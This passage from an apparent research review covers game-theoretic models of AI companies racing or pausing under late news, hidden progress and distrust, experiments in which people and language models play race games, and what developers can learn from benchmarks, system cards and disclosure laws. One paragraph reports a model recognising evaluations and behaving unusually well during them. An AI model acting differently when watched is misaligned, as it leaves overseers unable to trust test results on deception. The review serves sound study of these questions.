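When news arrives quickly, this advantage is small. In the original example, stopping second is worth about 7.5/w more than stopping first. If the average lag is a month, w is 12 and the advantage is roughly 0.6. While both companies race, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 a year, so an advantage of 0.6 can justify only about a month of waiting. With an average lag of a week, the advantage could justify only about a week of waiting.

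Fudenberg and Koh prove this more generally. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most of order 1/w, so it shrinks towards zero as the lag does. The proof requires that a rival's progress always does some minimum proportional harm to profit, and that both this harm and the hazard are bounded.

The guarantee can be weak. In the original example, the formula gives a limit only when the average lag is shorter than about three weeks. With a lag of one week, it limits the expected overshoot to about five months. At a hazard of 1 a year, the chance of disaster could then be as high as one in three. The actual overshoot may be much smaller, because the limit covers every equilibrium.

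### A rival that may never stop

So far, each company has been sure its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They call the other type rational. If a company is rational with probability p, the odds that it is rational are p/(1 − p), so odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%.

Two rational companies can stop simultaneously, each expecting the other to do the same. They can also stop sequentially, with the second company stopping when it hears that the first has stopped.

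In a simultaneous stop, a company is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival has stopped, waiting for proof is worth (1 + w/r)/(r + w + λ − α), which is less than 10 because the danger continues in the meantime. But if the rival never stops, a company that waited for proof has avoided falling behind. In a sequential stop, the temptation is simply to keep racing.

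The table uses the original payoffs and odds of 0.09. Simultaneous stopping is an equilibrium if the value in the second column is at least as high as the value in the third, and a developer does better by stopping first if the value in the fourth is higher than the value in the fifth.

| News rate w | Stop together now | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
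| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When w, the rate at which news arrives, is 0.3, the companies can stop together because waiting for proof takes too long. When w is 1, each would rather wait, so a simultaneous stop fails, but news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. When w is 3, news is fast enough that stopping first is worthwhile. Between rates of about 0.43 and 1.79, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. If the unit of time is a year, shortening the average lag from three years to one therefore makes things worse, and stopping becomes possible again only when the lag falls below about seven months.

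Faster news has this double effect because it changes the required odds in opposite directions. If the rival turns out never to stop, having stopped costs a company 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 either way. The odds needed for each kind of stop are this cost divided by what the company gains if the rival is rational:

simultaneous: 0.44 / (10 − value of waiting for proof)

sequential: 0.44 / (value of stopping first − 1.18).

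Faster news raises both values on the right, so a simultaneous stop requires higher odds and a sequential stop requires lower odds.

Fudenberg and Koh use these thresholds to define three regions of trust:

- With low trust, below both thresholds, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, high enough for a simultaneous stop but not a sequential one, immediate stopping and perpetual racing are both equilibria.
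- With high trust, above the sequential threshold, perpetual racing by two rational companies is no longer certain in any equilibrium. Its probability is at most the square of the threshold divided by the odds, so odds of twice the threshold limit it to 25%.

The medium region disappears when news arrives fast enough that the sequential threshold falls below the simultaneous one. In the example, this happens when w is about 0.91.

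### How much does the double effect matter?

If the odds that each company is rational are 0.09, both are rational less than 1% of the time. In all other cases, at least one of them races on until disaster, however fast the news arrives. With these payoffs, faster news can backfire only if each company thinks its rival has less than about a 12% chance of being rational.

The effect can occur with much more trust when the race is less dangerous, though in the 6% example it requires very slow news. Suppose each company in that example gives its rival an 80% chance of being rational. The companies can stop together if the average lag is at least 11 years, and one of them can stop first if the lag is below about four and a half years. At lags in between, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

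If news takes only months to arrive, a company's confidence that its rival is rational matters more than the speed of the news. With a six-month lag in the 6% example, stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 48% chance of being rational. Instant news would lower that figure only to 44%, because a company that stops first still cannot know in advance whether its rival would stop too.

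### Companies that can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can change speed at any time, and the frontier is dangerous only when it is ahead of society's safety measures, such as alignment research and institutional preparedness. The level these measures have reached is the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed fraction g of the companies' maximum speed. A company can therefore avoid danger without stopping by "pacing", Fudenberg and Koh's term for advancing no faster than the safety threshold does.

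Suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed, the discount rate is still 10%, and the effects of progress on profit are still 5% and −2.5% a year. Suppose also that the hazard is zero up to the safety threshold and constant at λ beyond it.

If both companies pace forever, their profits grow by 1.25% a year without danger. If both race forever, their profits grow by 2.5% a year but they face the hazard λ, so they prefer pacing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), or 1.25% a year.

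A second cutoff determines whether racing can persist. Suppose Alder is at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of Birch, and Birch always races. If Alder slows to the pace of safety, it gives up (1 − g)α, or 2.5% a year, of profit growth but avoids the hazard until Birch catches up. If λ is above 2.5%, slowing down is worthwhile for Alder even though Birch never slows.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. They find three cases:

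- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium of this kind do companies that start level at the safety threshold pace forever.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, they replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing one does.

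Companies therefore race when the danger is low, even though it may still be too high for everyone else. A hazard of 1% a year falls below the lower cutoff, but it adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over 50 years. The companies in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies gave any weight to society's losses.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, mainly because it reduces the extra growth a company can get by racing. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient companies give more weight to the higher danger later in the race.

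The pacing strategy does not always lead to safety if the frontier starts ahead of the threshold. In the example with λ at 2%, two companies that are level will pause only if safety would catch up within about 2.9 years. If it would take longer, both do better by racing forever. So restraint that would have been worthwhile early on may not be once the frontier is too far ahead.

If companies' strategies can depend on the whole history of the race, the threat of racing forever can sustain pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if profits grow fast enough with a company's own progress, taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold can sometimes earn both companies more than pacing would, though it is more dangerous for everyone.

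### Capabilities hidden until deployment

The results above assume that companies see each other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add the fixed deployment lag, L, during which a new model is hidden from the rival, brings in no profit and causes no danger.

Suppose both companies are pacing and Alder secretly switches to full speed, which Birch doesn't notice for a period L. By then Alder has built a lead of (1 − g) × L, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. Alder keeps this lead even if Birch responds by racing. If the lag is one year and pacing means working at half speed, the lead equals six months of full-speed work.

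Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 says when the companies can sustain pacing despite this temptation. It covers equilibria in which neither company randomises:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and the highest hazard the frontier could ever reach is below (1 − g)α, they can sustain joint pacing if and only if L is no longer than a cutoff L*.
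- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain joint pacing at every lag.

Racing together is also an equilibrium outcome in all three cases, however long the lag is. The proposition does not cover the case where the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs but the hazard eventually reaches the upper one.

The cutoff L* is the lag at which secretly racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. With a constant hazard, let k = r + λ − α + βg. Secret racing is then worth

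(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r + λ − α + β).

The first term is the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that is still pacing, and the second is the profit after the rival starts to race. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 11.4 in the example. Setting the two values equal gives these cutoffs:

| Hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag at which the companies can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
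| Below 1.25% a year | None |
| 1.3% | 5.6 months |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years |
| 2% | 10 years |
| 2.5% or more | Any lag |

A one-year lag prevents pacing only if the hazard is between 1.25% and about 1.36%. At lower hazards, the companies would race even if they could see everything, and at higher ones they can pace despite the lag.

Secrecy matters more when progress mainly takes profit from the rival. If a company's own progress raised its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowered it at 45%, the two cutoffs would be 2.5% and 25%. At a hazard of 5%, the longest tolerable lag would be 16 months.

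Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal work, such as the research organisation METR, could make this commitment possible. Their result supports disclosure only when the lag is what prevents pacing. Disclosure wouldn't help if companies would rather race even without the lag, and it wouldn't by itself move them from a racing equilibrium to a pacing one.

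### Hidden restraint and hidden progress

Late news hurts the more cautious company in both papers, but the incentives to disclose differ. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that has stopped wants its rival to know as soon as possible, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that has secretly sped up wants its rival to find out as late as possible. A company that has stopped would probably welcome inspectors, but one that was racing would not, so companies have to commit to inspection before they are tempted to cheat.

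Inspectors also need different evidence to confirm a stop than to expose a secret advance, because they have to rule out development everywhere in the company rather than find just one undisclosed model.

Faster news backfires only in *Racing to Ruin*, and only when the companies doubt each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no type of company that never slows down, so it cannot show whether distrust would have a similar effect there.

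The results on hidden progress also seem to conflict with Hopenhayn and Squintani's finding that secrecy can slow a race. In their model, a company that can see its rival's progress uses that information to release just before the rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the company uses it to punish a rival that moves too fast. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether companies would use what they learn to enforce restraint or to get ahead.

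### Where the danger comes from

In *Racing to Ruin*, developing a model is dangerous even if nobody deploys it, but in the deployment-lag version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a hidden model is harmless. If hidden models were dangerous there too, a company that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned any extra profit. Cheating would be less tempting, but a company that cheated anyway would endanger both companies before its rival could react.

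*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that only the frontier matters, so one company alone is as dangerous as two. Suppose each active company contributed half of the hazard in the original example. An unnoticed stop would then be worth 1/(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18, exactly as much as racing forever. Alder would lose nothing by stopping first, even if Birch never found out. The coordination problem in this example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only the frontier matters.

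### What if companies disagree about the hazard?

Both papers assume that the companies know the hazard and agree on it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that learns of its rival's stop compares the hazard with its gain from further progress. With a gain of 0.5, a company that believes the hazard is 1 will stop, but one that believes it is 0.4 will continue. The second company is rational, but it behaves like the type that never stops. When Alder estimates whether Birch would follow its stop, it therefore has to include the chance that Birch considers the technology safer than Alder does.

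The same applies if the companies are asymmetric. If Birch agreed that the hazard was 1 but would gain 1.2 from further progress, it would also continue after Alder stopped.

If the companies didn't know the hazard, they would also learn about it by surviving. Suppose both think the hazard is equally likely to be 1 a year or zero. After a year of racing without a disaster, their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous would fall from 50% to 27%. They would then be more willing to continue, and slow news would give them more time to become confident. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company can learn about danger by letting its rival release first. Waiting protects a company less in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a disaster would end its profits as well as its rival's.

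### What if the news is unreliable?

In *Racing to Ruin*, a report that a rival has stopped is always true. Suppose instead that Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch has stopped, and that its source reports a stop in 50% of cases when there has been one and 5% of cases when there has not. After a report, the chance that Birch has really stopped is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) ≈ 53%.

If Alder stops in response, there is a 47% chance that it will be stopping first by mistake.

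Companies would also have a reason to claim falsely that they had stopped. With a one-month lag in the original example, stopping first is worth 9.1. If Alder could convince Birch that it had already stopped, Birch would stop, and Alder could then stop too and receive the full 10. A company that is still racing would gain from announcing that it had stopped, so Birch has little reason to believe such an announcement if it cannot check it.

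Alder's own profit may give it information that the model leaves out. Birch's progress erodes Alder's profit, so the erosion should slow when Birch stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's decision depends only on whether the news has arrived. Real sales fluctuate for many reasons, but a company that watched them closely might notice a rival's stop sooner than the assumed lag implies.

### More than two companies

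With perfect monitoring, the ceiling still holds when there are more companies. Each company that stops there knows that the others will see it stop and then face the same decision with one fewer active rival. This repeats until only one company is still active, and it prefers to stop too.

Delays and distrust become more serious with more rivals. If each rival hears the news independently at rate w, the average time until all have heard is 1.5/w with two rivals and about 2.1/w with four. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is 41%. In the two-company example with a 6% hazard, stopping first required at least a 44% chance that the rival was willing to stop, even with instant news. That threshold would differ with five companies, but a single unwilling rival would still keep the danger going.

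The number of companies and their resources may also affect how much danger they accept. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

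## Experiments on racing and timing with people and language models

The models above assume that developers choose their best replies, or behave as if they do. Experiments can test whether people do this in simple games played for small amounts of money. In the experiments below, people respond to hidden costs much as the theory predicts. None of them compares races where players can see a rival's progress with races where they cannot.

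### A race in which rivals see each other

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 finished. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Participants acted as companies racing for "technological supremacy", each against a randomly matched, anonymous competitor.

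In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. If both players choose Safe, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end, by any margin, wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 points each.

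Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faces a 20% chance when the maximum is 60%. A setback does not harm the rival, so the game has no disaster that hurts both players.

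After every round, each player saw both players' latest moves, total earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Players did not know what the rival would choose next or when the race would end, but nothing else about the rival was hidden.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn from simple strategies, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. The last column gives the share of Unsafe moves from the second round onwards.

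| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Some Unsafe moves make sense even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize instead of half, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. But two players who always choose Unsafe can expect to earn about an eighth of what two players who always choose Safe earn. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

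Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. The higher rate of Unsafe moves in the 10% treatment is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between treatments are not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

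### Did falling behind matter?

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This might be imitation or self-defence, but it might also reflect lasting differences between pairs. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's move fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

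The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, however, being ahead slightly raised the estimated chance of another Unsafe move. Averaged over all situations, being behind did not clearly increase Unsafe moves.

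Progress in this game also depends on past choices. Players who prefer Unsafe will tend to be ahead, so comparing leaders with laggards mixes the effect of being ahead or behind with the effect of that preference. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two effects.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a competitor that is behind and can see the leader's capability chooses less safety than the leader. The behaviour after two Safe moves fits that prediction, but the rest of the data doesn't clearly support it.

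### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and the software showed both copies the state of the race before each move.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
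| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it played differently from people. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, and the rival's previous move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The language models also varied less from race to race than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, people's races included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two.

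Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. These choices were close to the ones that would earn a pair the most in the table of expected earnings, and they depended on risk much more than people's choices did. But a model that plays against a copy of itself has an advantage that companies lack, because both copies tend to reason alike. If one chooses restraint, the other probably will too.

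Another comparison for the language models' behaviour is an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When players copy success closely, they choose Unsafe 99% of the time if the maximum risk is 10%, 98% if it is 60% and 2% if it is 90%. People's rate of Unsafe choices did not drop this sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human rates only by making players copy success weakly and often switch strategies at random.

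Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. Neither model showed a steady effect of adding rivals. The payoffs per round also change with the number of companies, so even a steady effect would be hard to interpret.

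In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was in last place and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that companies that had already made many Unsafe moves were simply more likely to be in the lead.

The prompt had a much larger effect than position did. In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the executive in the prompt from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured before the race, predicted almost nothing about how they played.

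A model may also fail to understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

A model's play in this experiment is weak evidence of how a company would behave. It is better evidence of how models respond to descriptions of a race. An AI company's release decision involves executives, investors and staff who have different interests and something to lose, while the model has nothing at stake. One sentence in the prompt can also make a cautious model play recklessly.

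### Investing first when costs are private

The older experiments on timing games are more useful as evidence on hidden information. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) studied 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who competed in groups of three to seize an investment. Its value started at 50 points and tended to rise, moving up or down by 3% five times a second. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost of investing, equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 80. The first to invest earned the value minus that cost, and the other two earned nothing.

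All three students watched the same value on their screens. They knew the range of possible costs, but not their rivals' actual costs. They learned whether a rival had invested only after the period ended. Each student played ten periods alone, then 25 against rivals, then ten more alone.

According to the theory, an investor with no rivals should wait until the value is 1.5 or 1.8 times the cost, depending on how the value moves and how soon the opportunity is likely to vanish. For a cost of 65, that means waiting for 97.5 or 117. With two rivals, an investor with cost C should act no later than when the value reaches

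(2C + 80) / 3,

which is 70 for a cost of 65. As in an auction, the investor balances a higher profit against a greater chance of losing.

Competition made the students invest much earlier. The median value at which they invested was 80 or 87 when alone, depending on the settings, and about 66 or 67 with rivals. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time. In a journal version of the paper, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) conclude that the experiment confirmed their model's main qualitative predictions.

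The students' behavior matched the theory less closely in two respects. They generally invested too early even when alone, so fear of rivals can't explain all their haste. The theory also predicts that investors with higher costs accept smaller profit margins, but students seem to have aimed for roughly the same margin whatever their cost. This simpler rule was reasonable, because in simulations against rivals who followed the theory exactly, using the best fixed margin reduced earnings by less than one cent per period compared with the full equilibrium strategy.

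Students' margins also shrank with experience. In periods when the value rose high enough to reveal almost everyone's choice, the estimated margin fell from about 7 points to 4 over the 25 periods in one setting, and from 8 to 3 in the other. Yet a fixed margin of 7.5 would have earned the most against the rivals they faced. Practice seems to have made them more afraid of losing the race than they needed to be.

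The experiment tested private costs but not public ones. The theory suggests that disclosure would make little difference here. If everyone could see the costs, the lowest-cost investor could wait until just before the value reached the second-lowest cost, which averages 65. With private costs, the formula above also has the lowest-cost investor investing at an average value of 65. Anderson and colleagues' exact solution is slightly lower because the opportunity may vanish, so hiding costs should, if anything, speed up investment a little.

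Hopenhayn and Squintani's argument that secrecy slows a race assumes that rivals can't see how valuable each firm's innovation has become. This experiment doesn't test that argument, because it had only one value and everyone could see it. It also doesn't test Ekström and Wang's prediction about a rival that may not exist, because each student knew that exactly two rivals could invest.

### Outlasting a rival when costs are private

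Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, used a similar approach to study when firms leave a market. In each of 20 rounds, 190 people played in pairs, with a new partner each time. A player received 100 points a second while both were in the market and 400 a second once alone. Staying in the market had a cost per second, which each player knew only for itself. A player who left could not return, and the other player saw the exit at once. Every second there was a 1% chance that the round would end. (Oprea and colleagues count 3,800 wars of attrition, but 95 pairs playing 20 rounds makes 1,900, so they probably counted each player's side separately.)

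Costs were equally likely to fall anywhere between 95 and 405 in half the sessions, and between 40 and 460 in the others. A player whose cost is below 100 makes a profit even while sharing the market and should never leave. The chance of facing such a rival was about 2% with the narrow range and 14% with the wide one. Because such a rival is possible, the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, much as the small chance of a stubborn player ensures in Levin's analysis.

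If L is the lowest possible cost, Oprea and colleagues' equilibrium condition implies that a player with cost c leaves after

100 × ∫ (400 − x) / ((x − L)(x − 100)) dx

seconds, where the integral runs from c to 400. This gives the following times:

| Cost per second | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 300 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| 250 | 30 | 23 |
| 200 | 87 | 63 |

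Oprea and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out rounds that ended too soon for anyone to have left in equilibrium. The higher-cost player left first 76% of the time, and the lower-cost player 18%. In the remaining cases, the round ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first.

Exit times were also close to the prediction, with a median difference of zero. The median difference between players' actual and equilibrium earnings was zero too. Contests were shorter with the wide range, as the theory predicts. Presenting costs as losses rather than as income given up by staying made no detectable difference.

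These results cover only part of the theory. The contest ends when one player leaves, so Oprea and colleagues could estimate exit times only for roughly the top two-thirds of the cost range. Players with low costs are prepared to stay the longest, so their plans are the hardest to observe. The students had also practised for ten rounds before the rounds that Oprea and colleagues analysed, but a company deciding whether to stop developing AI has no such practice.

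Behaviour can fit the theory less well when nothing is hidden. Oprea and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, in which three players with full information waited for one of them to volunteer. In equilibrium, one particular player should have volunteered, but that player did so only 41% of the time. The games are too different to compare directly, but the result is a reason to doubt that disclosure would lead the weaker of two companies to quit immediately, as it does in some of the equilibria described earlier.

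### Hidden progress, late news and changing costs

These experiments do not test the theory's central claims about hidden progress. *Racing to the Precipice* ranks races by what teams know about capability, and Hopenhayn and Squintani compare secret progress with public progress. To test either comparison, an experimenter would have to change what players see while keeping the payoffs the same. Fernández Domingos and Han write that repeated race experiments are rare and cite Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as an exception. They propose adding transparency and monitoring to their own design.

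Their game could be adapted fairly easily. Half the pairs could play the existing version, while each player in the other half would see only their own moves and progress until the race ended. If seeing an Unsafe move makes a rival choose Unsafe too, the two players' moves should be less correlated when they are hidden. Average safety could still rise or fall, because a player who can't see a rival's Safe moves might assume the rival is choosing Unsafe.

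Testing Fudenberg and Koh's results on late news would require larger changes to the existing experiments. In the race experiment, players can slow down but not stop, and a setback harms only the player who suffers it. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, players can stop, but the rival sees this immediately and there is no shared disaster. A test of *Racing to Ruin* would need both a danger to both players and a delay before each learns that the other has stopped. It could then show whether players stop together or continue because they doubt that the other will respond.

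The biggest gap is the lack of an experiment that combines noisy signals with changing costs, which is probably closest to a real AI developer's position. In the preemption experiment, the value of the investment changes but everyone sees it exactly, while in the exit experiment, costs are private but stay fixed throughout a round. Neither experiment tests Gieczewski's prediction that companies fight until changing conditions reach a threshold. Neither shows what players learn from a rival's decision to stay when each has different, imperfect evidence about those conditions.

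An experimenter could test this by letting costs drift during the exit game and giving each player a separate, slightly inaccurate reading of them. In one version, the drift would raise one player's cost and lower the other's. In a second, both costs would rise or fall together. As in the earlier Alder and Birch examples, a rival's decision to stay would be bad news in the first version and good news in the second. Players who understood this would exit sooner in the first version and stay longer in the second.

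## What AI developers know about one another

AI developers can learn a lot about the models their rivals have released, but much less about the models those rivals are still building. Little of the available evidence would reliably show that a rival had stopped building one.

### Released models and benchmark scores

A released model is the most informative signal a developer sends. Birch can test Alder's model for itself, so Alder gains little by exaggerating. But the signal comes too late for Birch to release first, and it shows only what Alder could do when it finished the model, perhaps months earlier.

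Benchmark scores often appear on the same day as the model and are easy to compare, but they depend heavily on the test set-up. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

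The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

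| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two published scores come from different effort levels, so the 37-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. At the same effort level, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points. With the Standard harness, changing only the effort level changes the score by up to 45 points.

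Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. Birch might use the Standard score to compare Astra with its own model, and the Provider Adapter score to judge what OpenAI can offer customers.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Those scores differ by 92 points, but with the same harness the improvement was 55 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

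Developers can also influence their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low results on ARC-AGI-3 and ran the test again with preserved reasoning and compressed conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The higher score may well be a fairer measure of what Sol can do, but developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one.

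A very high score can also hide further progress. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as having reached the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 can measure. A much better model would get about the same score, so rivals could not tell from the score how far ahead it was.

Tests without such a ceiling can have wide margins of error. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists estimates of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If time horizons double every four months, Anthropic's model is about four months ahead. But the range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, or about 14 months of progress at that rate. The comparison is probably more reliable than that range suggests, because an unusually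 easy or hard set of tasks would affect both models.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the danger under public information is greatest in close races. But with evidence this noisy, two developers could easily disagree about whether their race is close.

### System cards and disclosure laws

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Rivals learn more about safety from a system card than from a benchmark score, but the developer writes the card and chooses most of the tests.

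The model's own behaviour can also distort test results. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in 2025 evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found that the model often recognised tests and then behaved unusually well. It openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time. Anthropic said it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception in its tests. A real developer may be unsure how safe even its own model is, whereas each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its exact level of safety and so knows it.

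System cards reveal little about how a developer built its model. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists the training data as public web pages up to March 2025, data from other companies and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated itself. A rival could infer that training continued until at least March 2025, but it would not learn how much of each kind of data Anthropic used.

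Some disclosure is now mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the public has no right to see the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, takes effect in January 2027.

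These laws are unlikely to reveal that a developer has stopped. A developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report when it stops, or while it is secretly training a better model. Its summaries of internal risks might show which it is doing, but they go to the state, not to rivals.

A developer can also comply without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any law could specify a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He interprets this as one document for the law and another "for real", though the two could differ simply because they serve different purposes.

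### Models that outsiders cannot use

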